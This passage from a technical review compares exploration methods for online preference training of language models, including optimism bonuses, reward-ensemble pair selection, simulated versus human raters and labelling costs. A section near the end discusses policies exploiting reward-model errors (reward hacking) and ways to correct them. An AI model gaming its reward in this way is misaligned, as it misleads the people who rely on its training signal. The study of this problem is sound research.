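If a bonus works through exploration, the model should write different responses during training. Li and colleagues found that, in the last round, GEB samples responses with a low log-probability under the reference policy more often than passive DPO does. They intended this, but longer responses could produce the same result, because each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that responses were slightly longer with a bonus, and they attribute the extra length to it. The average response to AlpacaEval prompts had 2,257 characters with passive DPO, 2,346 with XPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO.

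The GEB bonuses barely changed distinct-$n$, a direct measure of variety that divides the number of different $n$-word sequences in a body of text by the total number of such sequences. For two-word sequences, it was 0.270 with passive DPO and 0.269 to 0.274 with the bonuses. For four-word sequences, it was 0.842 with passive DPO and 0.842 to 0.845 with the bonuses. The bonus $-\pi$, which did best on Mistral, scored slightly below passive DPO for two- and three-word sequences. There is therefore little sign here that GEB broadens what the model writes, although distinct-$n$ measures wording rather than ideas, so a model could propose new kinds of answers without changing it much.

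The bonus doesn't seem to make responses much less coherent. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score the coherence of sampled responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (meaningless). Under the KL penalty, passive DPO averaged 1.24, and the GEB variants averaged between 1.08 and 1.32.

For DEPO, Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured how evenly the compared pairs spread over the directions of their 512-dimensional feature space. They report an effective dimension of 73% of the maximum for passive DPO, 75% for XPO, 77% for POPO and 81% for DEPO. They also report that the ten strongest directions account for 69% of the variation for passive DPO and 59% for DEPO.

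These figures contradict each other under the definitions given. If $\lambda_i$ is the variation along direction $i$, the effective dimension is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. When ten directions contain 69% of the total variation, the effective dimension is at most $10/0.69^2$, or about 21, which is 4% of 512. The order of the methods may still be right, but the numbers aren't a reliable measure of how much coverage improved.

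### A small bonus, and a choice that matters more

GEB performed about equally well with weights that made the bonus between one hundredth and one millionth of the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the labels, and smaller ones gave the same results as passive DPO. This wide range makes the method easy to tune, but it is surprising that such a small term has any effect. The size of a term in the loss doesn't determine the size of its gradient, so the bonus may affect training more than the ratio suggests.

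XPO's results were similarly insensitive to the weight of its bonus. Chen and colleagues started the weight at 0.001, a hundred times the weight Xie and colleagues used, but XPO led passive DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by about 2 points in both cases. The setups differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but if the bonus caused the gain, the gain would probably depend more on the bonus's weight.

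The choice of opponent has a clearer effect. Chen and colleagues trained passive DPO once with both responses from the current policy, and once with one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. The gap in average reward was much larger, −0.02 against −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, as its main results and discussion show.) SE-POPO's bonus raised the average reward on the same prompts by only 0.63.

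Zhang, Tang and colleagues report the same pattern for DEPO. It reached a win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, compared with 91.7% and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference. The −2.63 and the reward after two rounds, −4.09, are identical to those that Chen and colleagues give for passive DPO, so this may not be separate evidence.

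Both results fit the argument that a weak opponent makes strong responses hard to tell apart. They fit poorly with XPO's main theorem, which assumes the weaker of the two opponents.

### The rater as judge, and the labels saved

Chen and colleagues use one reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the final models on held-out and AlpacaEval prompts, as do Zhang, Tang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that in a real deployment people both provide the labels and judge the product, so a benchmark with a different judge tests a mismatch that rarely occurs.

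Testing a method with the same reward model that rated its training responses is reasonable for measuring how quickly it learns what its rater likes. But a reward model overrates some responses that people would dislike, and a method that explores more widely may find more of them. The test then counts these mistakes as successes. The math and programming experiments avoid this problem because programs check the answers.

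Even when the training rater judges the responses, the bonus saves few labels. In Chen and colleagues' test on held-out prompts, passive DPO's win rate rose from 66.59% after two rounds to 72.37% after three, while SE-POPO finished at 73.33%. At its third-round pace, passive DPO would have closed that gap in another sixth of a round, so SE-POPO saved about 5% of the labels. DEPO finished at 74.1%, against 72.5% for passive DPO, and the same calculation gives a saving of about 8%.

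These estimates are rough because progress usually slows as training continues. If it slowed here, passive DPO would need more than a sixth of a round to catch up, and the savings would be larger. A better experiment would train both methods to the same quality and count the comparisons each one used. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the advantage of a bonus grows, stays the same or disappears with more labels.

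These experiments also don't test the theory's main prediction, that passive exploration falls further behind as $\beta$ shrinks. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained DEPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and its win rates on AlpacaEval prompts were 92.3%, 92.8% and 92.1%. But they adjusted the bonus weight along with $\beta$ and did not run passive DPO at each value, so the results can't show whether the gap widens.

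## Experiments that use reward uncertainty to pick which responses are compared

Adding a bonus to iterative DPO saved roughly 5% to 8% of the labels. Reported savings are much larger, between 50% and 90%, in experiments that use an ensemble of reward heads to choose which responses the rater compares. However, one of the 90% figures comes from an experiment in which the language model is never trained, and the other from a comparison with offline training, so neither uses plain online RLHF as the baseline.

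### A fixed language model with a learning reward model

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. In each round they took 32 prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, had Gemini Nano write 100 candidates for each prompt, and sent two of them to a simulated rater. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, and it predicted 75.5% of human choices correctly on held-out helpfulness data. Its labels were noisy, and it chose the same response only about 62% of the time when given the same pair twice. That is about how often a rater would repeat its choice if it had a 74% chance of choosing one of the two responses each time.

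Each test of a reward model started with 100 generated responses to a new prompt. The simulated rater compared the response that the reward model scored highest with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The results are averages over 2,048 prompts and five random seeds.

Passive sampling needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann sampling was the best of the methods without an uncertainty estimate. It worked best at low temperatures, where it compares the candidates with the highest estimated rewards, but it still needed far more labels than double Thompson sampling. Always including the top-scoring candidate didn't improve Boltzmann sampling.

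Boltzmann sampling is an important control because any method that labels good responses has an advantage on the test. The reward model has to pick the best of 100 candidates, but a random pair includes that candidate only 2% of the time. Part of the gain over passive sampling therefore comes from comparing the kind of responses that the reward model has to rank in the test. In online RLHF, plain sampling also gets some of this benefit, because the policy writes better responses as it improves.

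The tenfold figure may also be too high because the reward model trained on only the latest 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling used about 3,000 labels, so all of them were kept, while the passive run had dropped about nine-tenths of its 30,000. The dropped labels had already shaped the reward model's weights, but the model could no longer train on them. A passive run that kept all its labels might have needed fewer than 30,000.

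Dwaracherla and colleagues use one prompt to illustrate how uncertainty helps. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The run with double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted the wrong winner, but its confidence interval always included the right one, and by 40,000 labels its prediction was correct. The Boltzmann run still favoured the wrong response.

The maximum-variance rule did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which is consistent with the concern that it uses labels on poor responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) evaluates a set of comparisons by how well they determine the parameters that matter for the final policy, a narrower goal than reducing all uncertainty about the reward.

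All the learning curves eventually flattened, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the small reward heads. The fixed language model also limits what any selection rule can achieve.

### SEA: choosing pairs while the policy learns

Liu and colleagues removed that limit by updating the policy after every small batch of labels, whereas the bonus experiments had only three rounds. They started from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The labels came from a Skywork reward model and always favored the response with the higher score, so they had no noise.

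On the 1-billion-parameter model, offline training reached a win rate of about 70% against reference summaries with DPO, IPO or SLiC as the loss. Passive online training did better, and SEA did better still with every loss and model size. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training to reach a given win rate.

SEA also beat two earlier exploration methods, XPO and active preference learning (APL). XPO was slightly better than passive training on the smallest model but worse on the larger ones. APL, which chooses pairs using the DPO policy's implicit reward, without an ensemble, saved many labels on the smallest model and almost none on the largest. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater, SEA still ranked first, followed by XPO, passive training and APL.

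Passive online training is the right baseline, but exploration accounts for only part of SEA's saving. SEA also trains the policy on labels from its own reward heads, which don't count towards the total. Liu and colleagues tested seven variants on the 1-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of these components.

| Variant | Pairs sent to the rater | Policy also learns from the reward heads' labels | Response used in the test |
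|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | No | One from the policy |
| 2 | Chosen by uncertainty | No | One from the policy |
| 3 (SEA) | Chosen by uncertainty | Yes | One from the policy |
| 4 | Passive | No | Best of several, by reward model |
| 5 | Chosen by uncertainty | No | Best of several, by reward model |
| 6 | Chosen by uncertainty | Yes | Best of several, by reward model |
| 7 | Chosen by uncertainty | Policy never trained | Best of several from the starting model |

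Variant 2 beat variant 1, and variant 5 beat variant 4, so choosing pairs by uncertainty helped even without the free labels. Adding those labels helped further in both cases. Variant 7, which resembles Dwaracherla and colleagues' system, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

No variant adds free labels from a reward model to a passive run, although a passive run could also train a reward model and use it to label extra pairs. SEA's saving would probably be smaller against such a baseline.

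It's also unclear whether variant 2 performs better because its labels reduce uncertainty. Pairs chosen by SEA's rule may differ more in quality than random pairs, and the policy learns more from such pairs under the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that double Thompson sampling trained the policy less efficiently because it picks two good responses, which produce small gradients. A run that compared the candidates with the highest and lowest average reward would show how much of the gain requires an uncertainty estimate.

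The ranking of the selection rules also changed once the policy could learn. SEA's rule for paid raters, which combines a Thompson draw with the highest-variance opponent, produced the best final policy. The maximum-variance rule came second and double Thompson sampling third. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses for comparison during training, which matters if users are the raters, and the maximum-variance rule produced the worst. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found double Thompson sampling far ahead with a fixed language model, so neither study's ranking holds for both fixed and learning policies.

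### Later tests on newer models

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) compared SEA with passive online DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with three seeds each. They used everyday prompts and up to about 30,000 labels from a reward model. SEA did better than passive training on both models. It also did better than COPO, which adds a count-based bonus to DPO, although the researchers had to adapt COPO to this setting. This is useful evidence for SEA because they were promoting their own method and had no reason to make SEA look good.

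Their method, AERO, also decides which prompts are worth a label. It generates 20 candidates per prompt, and each reward head votes for its favourite. The vote entropy is

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for candidate $j$. If ten heads all choose the same candidate, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two, it is 0.69. AERO sends the prompts with high entropy to the rater and lets the reward heads label the others. The heads' own labels train only the policy, because training the heads on them would reinforce their mistakes.

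AERO also discards pairs for which every head's prediction is close to 50%. It computes the entropy of each head's prediction and drops the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. It would drop a pair if all the heads predict 50%, which gives an average of 0.69, but keep one if half predict 90% and half predict 10%, which gives 0.33.

AERO beat passive training by a larger margin than it beat SEA. Its lead over SEA suggests that labels are more useful on some prompts than on others, but the two methods also use the heads' labels differently, so prompt selection may not explain the whole lead.

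*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random pairs with pairs chosen by a version of APL, under each of several raters ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were trained by online DPO. The chosen pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long.

APL did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with a safety reward model as the rater, random selection lowered its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average. The standard deviation across runs was large, at 15.9 points, because only some runs collapsed. With APL, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

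This is good evidence against APL but only weak evidence against exploration with an ensemble. APL selects the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap means the model already predicts the winner confidently, so the label adds little if the model is right. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees is quite different. The result also matches SEA's experiments, in which APL's advantage disappeared on the largest model.

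### Four ways to train Gemma

Asghari and colleagues ran a larger experiment in March 2026 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, math, science and other topics, and each prompt received one label. The labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, so the assumption behind the learner's reward model held exactly.

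The policy generated candidate responses by sampling each token from the five most likely. In the final test, it always used the most likely token, and the rater compared its responses with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the rater's average probability of preferring the trained model's response.

The four arms differ in more than when they update.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Online with exploration |
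|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sent to the rater | Random | Random | Random two of sixteen | Two of sixteen with the highest variance |
| Reward model | Fitted once | Refitted from scratch every 25,600 labels | Updated every 64 labels | Updated every 64 labels, with an ensemble |
| Pairs that train the policy | Random | Random | Labelled pair, plus best and worst of sixteen | Labelled pair, plus best and worst of sixteen |
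| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The experimental arm that used exploration matched the win rate of offline training with fewer than 20,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for offline training. Asghari and colleagues say that gains in earlier work were twofold to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts.

They also tried to train the policy online without a reward model, as online DPO does. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online arm. If this holds elsewhere, a team that runs online DPO might save more labels by adding a reward model than by exploring.

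### The affirmative nudge

During online training in this system, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. The affirmative nudge, a small change to the policy update, prevents this drop.

For each ordered pair of responses $(y, y')$, the update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ by the signal

$$p(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac12,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction. Each pair enters in both orders. If the model gives $y$ a 60% chance of winning, $y$ gets a signal of $+0.1$ and $y'$ gets $-0.1$, so one response becomes more likely and the other less likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters. The penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the reference policy, unlike the penalty in the proofs.

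The nudge adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to both signals. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a value chosen here only for illustration, the signals in the example become $+0.12$ and $-0.08$. Asghari and colleagues compared the nudge with two other remedies, stopping at an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, and both led to lower win rates. They don't publish the value of $\epsilon$, and they say their description isn't meant to be detailed enough to reproduce the results.

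They also don't explain why the nudge works. The candidates contain only tokens from the five most likely at each step, so adding a constant to every signal raises the probability of those tokens at the expense of all others. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average, because its pushes on all responses would cancel out. Without the nudge, pushing down rejected responses could gradually shift probability to tokens that the policy never samples and the reward model never scores. This may cause the collapse, though nobody has tested this.

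The nudge makes this system's policy update favour familiar text, because it raises the probability of responses that the current policy has just written. XPO's bonus, as Xie and colleagues ran it, pushes in the opposite direction.

### Online updating and exploration as separate gains

The tenfold saving is the saving from online updating multiplied by the further saving from exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four arms, but they give no values for plain online training and don't state how many labels exploration saves compared with it. As a hypothetical example, if plain online training needed 100,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online updating would cut the labels needed by a factor of 2 and exploration by a further factor of 5, whereas if it needed 40,000, the factors would be 5 and 2.

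In the plot, periodic and plain online training both do better than offline training, and exploration does better than either. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, also concludes that the two simpler methods help but don't match exploration. So choosing pairs by uncertainty improves on online updating alone, but the published numbers don't show whether it accounts for most of the tenfold saving or a small part of it.

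The comparison between the two online arms is fairly well controlled. Both generate sixteen candidates, update after every 64 labels, use the nudge, and train the policy on the best and worst candidates. Training on those candidates reduces a weakness of the SEA experiments, where the choice of pairs for the rater also determined most of what the policy learned from. Some overlap remains because the labelled pair also trains the policy here. The exploring arm also has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues report that a larger head didn't help the other arms.

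The comparison between offline and online training is less controlled. Besides fresh labelled responses, the online arm has the nudge and trains its policy on the best and worst of sixteen candidates instead of a random pair. Offline training could also use the best and worst candidates, since this takes no extra labels. Even an exact figure for the gain from online training would therefore not measure the value of fresh responses alone.

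None of the later experiments by Singhal, Oh and their colleagues reran this system.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. They fitted a curve to each of the two arms:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels. The parameter $a$ is the number of labels at which the trained model would draw level with the starting model. The parameter $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. With $b = 0.1$, ten times as many labels multiply the loss rate by 0.79, so a win rate of 70% rises to 76%.

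Let $b_{\text{exp}}$ and $b_{\text{off}}$ be the exponents for exploration and offline training. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the gain in label efficiency grows in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1}.$$

Asghari and colleagues don't publish the fitted exponents, but their headline figures imply that the exponent for exploration is about 2.2 times the one for offline training. The gain rises from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, a hundredfold rise over a fiftyfold increase in labels. The next table keeps the measured match between 20,000 and 200,000 labels and varies only the ratio of the exponents.

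| Ratio of exponents | Projected gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.4 | 2,400 | 2.4 billion |

A 10% error in the offline exponent alone would move the projection to about 460 or 2,600. Errors of that size are easy to make when the curves are flat. If $b$ is 0.1 and the win rate is 70%, raising it by one point takes 40% more labels. With 1,000 test prompts, the measured win rate could be off by about a point.

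The projection also extends far beyond the data. The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, but the projection requires the exploration curve to hold out to 5 times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. With all 200,000 labels, offline training only just matched what exploration reached with 20,000, so every gain estimated beyond that point depends on extrapolating the offline curve. At 200,000 exploration labels, where that arm's data end, the implied gain is already about 150-fold.

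The formula assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, which can't happen if the starting model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts. For example, when a prompt asks for a one-word answer, two correct responses will each win half the time. If a fifth of the prompts were like this, no policy could win more than 90% of the time.

A ceiling could lower or raise the gain. If exploration stopped improving after 200,000 labels, its gain at 1 million would be about 30. If offline training levelled off first, no number of offline labels would match exploration, and the gain would have no finite value. The second case is quite plausible. Asghari and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hou and colleagues, who found that existing RLHF methods improve very little with much more preference data.

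The Weekly Salt considers the measured gain solid within the simulation but is more cautious about the thousandfold figure, because it's an extrapolation and the whole study relies on one simulated rater.

Much of the projected growth could also come from online updating. Offline training collects labels only on responses from the original model, so it would probably fall further behind any online method as labels accumulate. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate only the offline and exploring arms, so their projection doesn't show whether exploration's lead over plain online training would grow or shrink with more labels.

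## Human raters, production pipelines and costs

Models or programs supplied the labels in the experiments with optimism bonuses and reward ensembles. No published experiment seems to have had people label pairs chosen for uncertainty, so nobody knows how much of a simulated saving, such as Google DeepMind's tenfold one, would carry over to human raters. People have labelled responses collected online without uncertainty-based selection, and developers have described informal ways of getting varied responses.

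### The closest test with people

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the closest test at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The data came from three sources:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model,
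- 52,000 comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples, usually sixteen, and
- 22,000 comparisons of responses from RLHF models, which Anthropic refreshed about once a week for five weeks.

They then trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

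So collecting labels on better responses helped when the raters were real people. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of fresh responses and best-of-sixteen selection, and neither uses an uncertainty estimate. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would favour the policy trained on later labels.

### How developers get varied responses

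Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they often deployed several versions of the model to crowdworkers at once. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta similarly drew the two responses in each comparison from different model variants, and also varied the sampling temperature. It gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds and again took the two responses from different models, some trained on different mixtures of data.

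Llama 3's raters could also edit the winning response, producing a third response ranked above both originals. Editing allows exploration that no sampling method offers, because a person can write something the policy would almost never generate.

In the more recent *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance samples candidates from its best internal models and filters them by length, edit distance and semantic similarity before people rank them. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes alternating offline preference training with online RLHF on two responses per prompt. None of these accounts mentions an estimate of reward uncertainty, though companies leave a lot out of such reports.

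Apple does estimate something related to uncertainty, but uses it to avoid uncertain prompts rather than seek them out. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an extra reward model that predicts how consistent the human labels for a prompt are with the model's own scores. Apple then trains the policy on the prompts with the highest consistency. The new prompt set raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7% and users' overall satisfaction by 1.3% to 2.0%. This doesn't show that labels on uncertain prompts are useless, because Apple selects prompts for a stage in which the reward model scores the responses, and it makes sense to avoid prompts on which those scores are unreliable.

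The Allen Institute for AI also favours pairs with a predictable winner. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it lowered the quality of the rejected responses, and the larger contrast between chosen and rejected responses improved DPO training. A reward ensemble would rarely select such a pair, since every head would already predict the winner.

Several recent developers collect no new human comparisons for this stage. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains a reward model on existing datasets, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has a language model compare every pair of responses to a prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an openly available reward model. JetBrains, in its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), uses only tasks that a program can check, to avoid noise from a reward model. Methods that reduce the number of human labels needed are of little use to these developers unless they start collecting labels again.

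### What a simulated rater leaves out

Simulated raters can be about as noisy as people. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater gave the same answer twice about 62% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and Apple's graders differ on 20% to 30% of pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement rates from earlier work of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

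A simulated rater that draws from the Bradley–Terry model makes independent random errors, which average out over many labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models tolerate a good deal of random label flipping. Human raters also make errors that don't average out. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. More labels from the same people would lower the reward model's uncertainty about such responses without correcting the error.

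Some labels do not reflect any real judgement by the rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Groups of people can also have preferences that no single reward function fits. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. With enough labels, all the heads of an ensemble would agree on this wrong prediction, and their low variance would wrongly suggest that the ensemble had learned the raters' preferences.

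A more realistic simulator could use data with many raters per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended prompts, including 25 ratings for each of 750 responses.

### Pairs that people judge badly

Label noise depends on which pairs raters see. Llama 2's raters said how strongly they preferred the response they chose, and Meta measured how often its reward models predicted that choice. The table shows each model's accuracy on its own kind of data.

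| Raters' stated preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures reflect both noise in raters' choices and the reward models' errors, but Meta also reports that raters agree with each other more when the two responses differ more. Choices also become harder to predict as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' reward model predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's responses, 70% of those in the best-of-sixteen data and 67% of those for the RLHF models.

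Ordinary simulators already include part of this effect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates a rater who makes more mistakes when two rewards are close, and the Bradley–Terry model implies the same thing. But a pair can also be hard to judge for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. For example, one of two long proofs may contain a subtle mistake that makes it worthless, and a hurried rater may miss it.

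If raters often guess on the pairs that the method picks, it could lose much of the benefit of seeking uncertainty. Suppose half the reward model's heads predict a 90% chance that a rater will prefer the first response, and the other half predict 10%. If one half is right, a label gives 0.53 bits of information about which half it is. If raters guess at random on half of such pairs, the chances become 70% and 30%, and a label gives only 0.12 bits. The method would then need more than four times as many labels to learn the same amount.

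It isn't clear whether ensembles pick pairs that are harder for people to judge. One example from Asghari and colleagues is a question about why the US government issued a 1933 order on gold. The pair with the least ensemble disagreement is two nearly identical sentences, so a human label would be wasted on it. In the pair with the most disagreement, both responses give the same main reason, but one adds historical background and the other quotes the article. Raters would at least see a difference, but their choice might depend mostly on taste.

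ByteDance's filters avoid near-duplicates without an ensemble and with less compute. A fair test with human raters would therefore compare pairs selected by uncertainty with random pairs that have passed a similarity filter.

Giving raters better tools and guidelines might also matter more than choosing better pairs for them to label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labelling improved a reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and strong language models. Such help would be most useful on the difficult pairs that an exploration method might select.

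### Does exploration exploit reward-model errors or correct them?

A response can score highly because the reward model is wrong about it. An optimism bonus makes this more likely because, as Chen and colleagues note, it leads to overestimates where uncertainty is high. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues for underestimating uncertain rewards instead, but warns that too much pessimism rules out good policies. The case for optimism depends on labels correcting the overestimates.

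Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh labels make this correction. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained a 410-million-parameter policy with much smaller reward models. Each of four rounds added labels on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the policy's score from the rater fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from the starting model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent.

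The reward model recovered from early mistakes more easily than the policy. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy never recovered. They got the best results by restarting from the original model each round and keeping all the old labels. This is a reason to prefer using uncertainty to choose pairs over adding a bonus to the policy's training loss.

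Wolf and colleagues sampled responses passively, whereas *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for errors by training a model to write responses that fool a reward model. Adding these responses to the reward model's training data made it harder to exploit and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit with a language model as the judge. Searching for errors can therefore help, provided that the reward model is then trained on them.

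Correcting errors may also help more than an optimism bonus. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares POWER-DL, its own method for countering reward hacking, with iterative DPO and XPO over three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 46.6% for POWER-DL and 42.4% for both DPO and XPO. On Arena-Hard, they were 42.1% for POWER-DL, 38.8% for DPO and 35.7% for XPO. The group was promoting its own method, and random seeds can move such scores by several points, but this is another rerun in which XPO shows no advantage over passive DPO.

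Labels correct only the mistakes that raters notice. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the reward model scored a confident, inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so a rater could easily choose the inaccurate account too, and the label would reinforce the error.

Some production practices weaken the correction further. ByteDance shows annotators the reward model's ranking as a starting point, which may lead them to repeat its errors. Cohere removes pairs from offline training when its reward model disagrees with the label. This removes mislabelled pairs, but also correctly labelled pairs that the reward model got wrong.

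### When sixteen candidates are worth the cost

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one response and $L$ the cost of a label. Choosing a pair from sixteen candidates instead of generating only two pays if it cuts the number of labels by a factor of more than

$$\frac{L + 16g}{L + 2g}.$$

The table assumes illustrative prices of $10 per million generated tokens, $1 per human label and half a cent per AI label. The short response has 284 tokens, the average in Llama 3's preference data, and the long one has 10,000, most of which could be reasoning that the rater never reads.

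| Label and response | Cost per label with two responses | Cost per label with sixteen | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, short | $1.006 | $1.045 | 1.04 |
| Human, long | $1.20 | $2.60 | 2.2 |
| AI, short | $0.011 | $0.050 | 4.7 |
| AI, long | $0.205 | $1.605 | 7.8 |

With human labels and short responses, exploration lowers the total cost if it saves almost any labels. If passive training needs 200,000 labels and exploration halves that, the total falls from about $201,000 to $105,000. With AI labels, the same halving raises the total from about $2,100 to $5,000. The twofold to fivefold savings in labels that Liu and colleagues measured for SEA would cover the added cost of exploration in most cases with human labels and long responses, but would barely cover it with AI labels and short responses.

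The break-even factor is lower if the pipeline generates the candidates anyway, as Asghari and colleagues' plain online arm does, because exploration then adds only the cost of the ensemble. Optimism bonuses don't require extra candidates either, but they saved few labels in experiments.

When humans provide the labels, their time could matter more than computing. Bai and colleagues raised crowdworkers' pay because best-of-sixteen responses took longer to appear. If exploration halved the number of labels but each took twice as long, a developer paying raters by the hour would save nothing on labeling.

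Discarding labels also raises the cost of each usable one. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which raters had called one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset that Nvidia's reward models use, collects three to five judgements per pair and drops pairs for which even the three most similar judgements differ widely. If a developer kept 70% of ordinary pairs but only 50% of uncertain ones, a usable label would cost 40% more for an uncertain pair than for an ordinary one.
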